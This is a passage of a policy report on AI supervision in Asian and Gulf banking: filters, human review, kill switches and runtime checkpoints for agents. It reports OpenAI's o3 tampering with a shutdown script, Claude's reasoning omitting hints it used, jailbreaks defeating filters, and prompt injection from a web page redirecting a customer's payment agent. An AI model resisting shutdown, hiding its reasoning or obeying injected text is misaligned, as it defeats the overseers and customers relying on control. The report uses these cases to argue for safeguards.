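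As a smaller step, supervisors could publish minimum contract terms for hosted models, which would not require new powers. The terms could include 120 days' notice of retirement, notice of material changes to servers, and a period in which the old and new versions run side by side. If a single regional bank asked for these, the vendor would offer only its standard terms. If MAS, the HKMA and the UAE's central bank all expected the same clauses, vendors would have a commercial reason to add them to their standard terms, and the bank in the example would have its 63 days.

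## What do supervisors rely on besides validation?

A system that validates well will still give some wrong answers, so supervisors also look for controls that catch errors as they happen, limit the harm they can do and hold a senior person accountable for them. The main controls are filters, human review, named managers and limits on what a system can do. Supervisors ask for human review most often, though the evidence on how well it works is among the most discouraging.

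### Filters on questions and replies

A filter is software that checks text going into or out of a language model and can block it, change it or send it to a person. The most detailed guide to filters for Singapore's banks is the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025). Ten banks wrote it with the consultancy Accenture, and the association released it on 24 March 2026. It describes filters that search for set phrases, filters that score text for unwanted content, and filters that use a second language model to check text against written criteria. When a filter finds a problem, the system can refuse the question, generate the reply again or add a caveat.

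For the fee assistant, a filter on questions could detect the word "stolen" and pass the customer to the fraud team before the model replies. A filter on replies could require every amount to appear in the passage the assistant retrieved. That rule would stop most invented fees with very little computation, but it would let through last year's fee if the assistant had retrieved last year's price list.

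A second language model can check more than the amounts, but it makes its own mistakes. In the Korean test of AI graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 80% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 8% of good ones. If the bank used an equally accurate filter on 4,000 replies a day, 80 of them wrong, it would stop 64 wrong replies and about 314 correct ones. Staff would need about 25 hours a day to answer those 378 customers themselves, at four minutes each. That is half the time people would need to read every draft, and 16 wrong replies would still get through.

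The handbook is voluntary. MAS wrote a foreword encouraging firms to use it, and the banks describe it as an initial guide. They suggest lighter controls for simple internal tools and possibly the full range for complex or customer-facing ones. They also say that a bank should drop a use of generative AI if it lacks the resources to control it properly. This is good advice, and a project team is unlikely to suggest it. The worked examples cover summarising documents and writing code, so a bank with a chatbot has to adapt them.

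The best evidence on filters comes from AI developers and concerns deliberate attacks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that filters trained on its own written rules cut the success rate of attempts to make one of its models produce forbidden content from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences, some of them filters. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

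A filter is worth having for the fee assistant, because most customers asking about a card charge aren't trying to attack it. But a system that can pay out money will attract people who keep trying until something works, so a bank shouldn't depend on filters to protect it.

### How often do people catch AI errors?

Hong Kong's HKMA and SFC both expect a person to check some AI output before it reaches customers. The Singapore banks' handbook bases the amount of human review on the risk. Occasional checks may be enough for a system that directs customers to a form, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person to look at every case. The banks also want a process for escalating bad outputs, including contacting the people who received them.

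All of this depends on reviewers noticing the errors. The earlier staffing calculation for Hong Kong was based on reviewers catching three quarters of them, which several studies suggest is optimistic.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%. Fees are easier to judge than mammograms because a reviewer can look them up, but that helps only if the reviewer does.

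Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to give a plausible wrong answer. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it. AI users who had first received a short training session on the tool did no better than those who hadn't.

Rare errors are even harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a target object in cluttered images. People missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1%. The task didn't involve AI, but it resembles reviewing drafts that rarely contain errors.

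Human review becomes less reliable as the assistant improves. A reviewer who spends 45 seconds on each draft reads 640 in an eight-hour day. If 2% are wrong, about 13 bad drafts come up each day, enough to keep the reviewer alert. If 0.1% are wrong, one comes up roughly every day and a half, and the reviewer will probably have stopped looking for errors.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think first, for instance by committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants also liked those designs least. A bank could apply this by having reviewers look up the Tokyo fee before opening the draft. If that doubled the time per reply to 90 seconds, the bank would need about 14 reviewers instead of seven, still far fewer than it would need to write every reply from scratch. The bank could plant wrong drafts to test whether reviewers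 caught enough additional errors to justify the extra time.

### A manager who answers for it

Supervisors can't examine every assistant, so they make particular people responsible. Under MAS's *Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct*, in effect since September 2021, firms should identify the senior managers responsible for core functions and be clear about their duties. Since 2017, Hong Kong's SFC has expected brokers and fund managers to name a "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, including information technology, risk management and key business lines. Dubai's DFSA authorises senior executive officers individually and addressed its 2026 letter on AI to them.

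None of these regimes was written with AI in mind, and responsibility for the fee assistant is split. The head of customer service runs it, the head of technology connects it to the vendor and the chief risk officer approves its rating. If it quotes last year's fee for three weeks, each can reasonably say that another was responsible. The bank's inventory needs to name one person responsible for the assistant, and that person needs the power to turn it off.

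Most of the evidence comes from the United Kingdom, which introduced a strict regime for senior bankers in 2016. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. That is weak evidence, because the firms were reporting to their supervisor on its own regime.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure TSB had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that a new model version is fine would be making much the same mistake. Accountability can make managers more careful, but this fine came five years after the failure, too late to help the customers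 who had been locked out.

### Limits, and the off switch

Limiting what a system can do gives the bank a known worst case, which testing can't. Suppose the bank turns the fee assistant into an agent that can refund card charges, with a limit of S$30 per refund and 200 refunds a day. However badly the model performs, the bank can't lose more than S$6,000 a day this way. A test that finds no errors puts an upper bound on how often the model fails, but not on how much one failure costs. The limit works only if ordinary software enforces it outside the model, because the model may fail to follow a prompt telling it not to exceed S$30.

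The strictest limit is to turn the system off, which the HKMA and the UAE's central bank expect banks to be able to do at short notice. MAS's draft guidelines mentioned kill switches. ASIFMA replied that these "may not be feasible for some architectures" and asked when MAS would accept one of four other controls instead.

| Control | What it does | For the fee assistant | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
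| Kill switch | Disables the whole system at once | The app shows the call centre's number | Long queues |
| Rate limiting | Caps the number of requests or actions in a period | At most 20 refunds an hour | Errors continue, more slowly |
| Fallback routing | Sends requests to another system or to staff | Customers get a menu of fixed answers | The fallback has to work |
| Feature flag | Turns one function off without new software | No replies about monthly allowances | Only functions that someone made switchable in advance |
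| Scoped disablement | Turns the system off for some users or products | No replies in Tamil | Staff must know where the fault lies |

ASIFMA's doubt is reasonable for some systems. If a bank turns off the model that screens payments for fraud, it must either stop payments or let them through unchecked, and both could do more harm than a faulty model. That is a reason to have a tested fallback ready, since a vendor outage could also take the model offline. The doubt doesn't apply to the fee assistant, because the call centre can take over its work.

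On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had no adequate procedures for responding to such an incident, and its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. One of their repairs made the problem worse. Knight needed someone with the authority to disconnect the system before anyone understood the fault, and banks also need to decide in advance who has that authority.

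With agents, the model must also be unable to tamper with the off switch. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 a set of tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they were finished. The model tampered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, but the precaution is easy to take. A bank can cancel the agent's access to the payment system, which stops it from making payments there whatever the model does.

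### Agents that act for the bank

Output testing is least informative for agents. A validator can grade the fee assistant's reply by reading it, but an agent can break a rule on the way to the right result, for example by opening another customer's records. It can also encounter combinations of steps that no test covered. Supervisors have therefore turned to checking each action as it happens.

On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of banks and technology companies published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. For every action, the system records what the agent proposes to do, why, and the supporting evidence. One component confirms that the agent is on the firm's register, another holds the firm's rules,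 and a third, the "disposition engine", compares the proposed action with those rules. The system keeps each decision in an audit log that nobody can edit unnoticed.

The engine has four possible outcomes. With invented rules for the refund agent, they might work as follows.

| Proposed action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Refund S$18 for the Tokyo charge, the customer's first refund this year | Auto-execute |
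| Refund S$25 to a customer who had one last month | Observe: the refund goes ahead and staff get a flag |
| Refund S$45 | Escalate to an employee |
| Refund a charge that the customer has reported as fraud | Deny, because the fraud team handles it |

Under this scheme, a person reviews only the S$45 case. Reviewers therefore see fewer but more doubtful cases, which should keep them more alert than reading thousands of good drafts would.

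The check can approve a wrong refund if the facts it uses are wrong. If the agent misreads the customer's message and records that the bank charged the card twice, the record will be consistent but wrong, and a S$18 refund will go through. The bank should make the engine look up the charge in its own database instead of relying on the agent's evidence.

A firm can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. It can build the agent to produce the record before each action, or it can add a gateway that intercepts requests from existing agents to the systems they use. The gateway is harder for an agent to bypass, but it would presumably capture less about the reason for an action. A cautious bank might use the gateway for anything that moves money and also have agents produce the fuller record where possible.

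The case studies, which involve Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, are good evidence that firms can fit such checkpoints to real tasks, from treasury payments to drafting client material. They reveal much less about how many harmful actions the checkpoints would stop, because industry members developed the framework and had an incentive to choose tasks that suited it. SAFR also isn't guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it creates no supervisory expectations and doesn't anticipate the content of later guidance.

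### Agents that act for the customer

A bank can register its own agents, but customers have started using their own. In a speech on 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that some people were giving agents the login details for their financial accounts, and advised against it because there was too little assurance of safety (reported in Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*). A bank can't tell from a correct password whether the customer or an agent entered it, or whether the agent is doing what the customer asked.

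MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol. According to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026), a bank would use it to learn an agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, its origin, and its reliability. The bank could then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate secure channel. MAS is also setting up a sandbox in which agents will manage companies' cash and make payments with digital money. Companies would set their agents' mandates, and banks would set the terms for accepting each instruction.

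The protocol would solve the identity problem but leave others. For example, text on a fraudulent web page could lead a customer's agent to pay a stranger. The agent's identity would be genuine, and the payment might be within its mandate. A narrow mandate would help, such as one that allows payments only to five named companies and no more than S$200 each. Chia made a similar point when he said that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger controls.

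Nobody has yet settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake, a question Chia himself raised. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), a research report on agents in American finance, had already listed it among the issues that consumers, merchants, banks and developers need clarified. Until the question is settled, banks have good reason to refuse customers' agents, and many have not yet offered them any terms or channel.

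MAS's October guidelines cover agents but leave the specifics to a consultation, which Tan reports is planned for 2027. According to Rajah & Tann, MAS also planned an industry group on emerging technologies, including agents. That group should give MAS practical experience to draw on by the time of the consultation.

### Agents against financial crime

The HKMA has instead encouraged banks to use agents against financial crime, where criminals are already quick to adopt new tools. Its circular of 22 June 2026, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), came with a report on how banks of different sizes use AI to reassess customers' risk, match faces against watch lists and spot companies whose accounts criminals use to move money. The next day the HKMA held a workshop on uses involving agents. Banks with significant operations in Hong Kong have already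 given the HKMA their implementation plans and must report progress when it asks.

The plans should let the HKMA see early which banks intend to use agents. But the circular sets no safeguards for agents, so banks rely on the HKMA's general AI principles and their own judgement.

An AI agent that reviews financial crime alerts is hard to check. Suppose it reviews 1,000 alerts a day, closes 900 and passes 100 to investigators. The investigators will spot most of the mistakes among the 100, but nobody looks at the other 900 unless the bank samples them. If 1% of the closed alerts were suspicious, the bank would miss nine cases a day, and a daily sample of 50 would include one of them about every two days. The bank should sample closed alerts more heavily at first and let the agent close only the simplest kinds on its own.

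### How much explanation should supervisors demand?

Filters, reviewers and limits all work even if no one understands the model. Model risk rules assume that someone understands it, because validators judge conceptual soundness by asking why a model should work.

In *Managing explanations* (2025), Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that existing model risk rules seldom mention explainability but implicitly require it, and that the usual techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate or unstable. A supervisor who applied the rules strictly could therefore stop banks from using models that perform better than their current ones. The paper suggests that supervisors might accept less explainable models if they perform better and the bank manages the risk in other ways, while keeping tighter restrictions on models used to calculate regulatory capital. It was published by the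 Financial Stability Institute, which the Bank for International Settlements and the Basel Committee set up to help supervisors, but it gives its authors' views and isn't an international standard.

If applied in full, the UAE's rule that a bank must understand a third party's method would exclude every hosted language model. Industry groups want supervisors to loosen such demands. ASIFMA says that monitoring outputs, through back-testing or a search for anomalies, may sometimes be an appropriate substitute. The Singapore handbook, produced by ten banks, goes further and says explainability is currently beyond banks' control.

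Critics can reply that validators need explanations to challenge a model effectively. The Japanese validators who sent back a property-price model could see its variables and say what was wrong with them. A validator who sees only outputs can report that a model fails 2% of the time, but can't say why or whether next month's failures will be worse. The business line will also find a percentage alone easier to dispute. Looser rules would also reward banks for choosing models that nobody can question.

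The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that, for decisions based on well-organised data such as credit records, models that people can read often perform about as well as opaque ones. Where that is true, a bank loses very little performance by using the readable model, and the case for looser rules mostly disappears.

This suggests that supervisors should ask whether a readable model would do the job nearly as well. For lending it often would, so they have little reason to relax the demand for readability. No readable model can hold a conversation about card fees, though a menu of fixed answers comes close for simple questions. Relaxing the demand also does less harm for card-fee questions, because a reviewer can check any reply against the price list without knowing how the model produced it.

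A bank may not be able to fill the gap by asking the model for its reasons, because the explanation can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used them. Its written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases. Current models may do better, but validators should still check the reasons a model gives.

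Agents make this demand harder to meet, because the bank has to explain a series of steps. The Paypers, a trade publication, gives the example of an agent that flags a customer for extra checks. The bank would need to show which data the agent used, how it resolved conflicts between sources and why it chose that action. A log like SAFR's can supply the data and the rules applied, but the bank would still depend on the model's own explanation of the choice.
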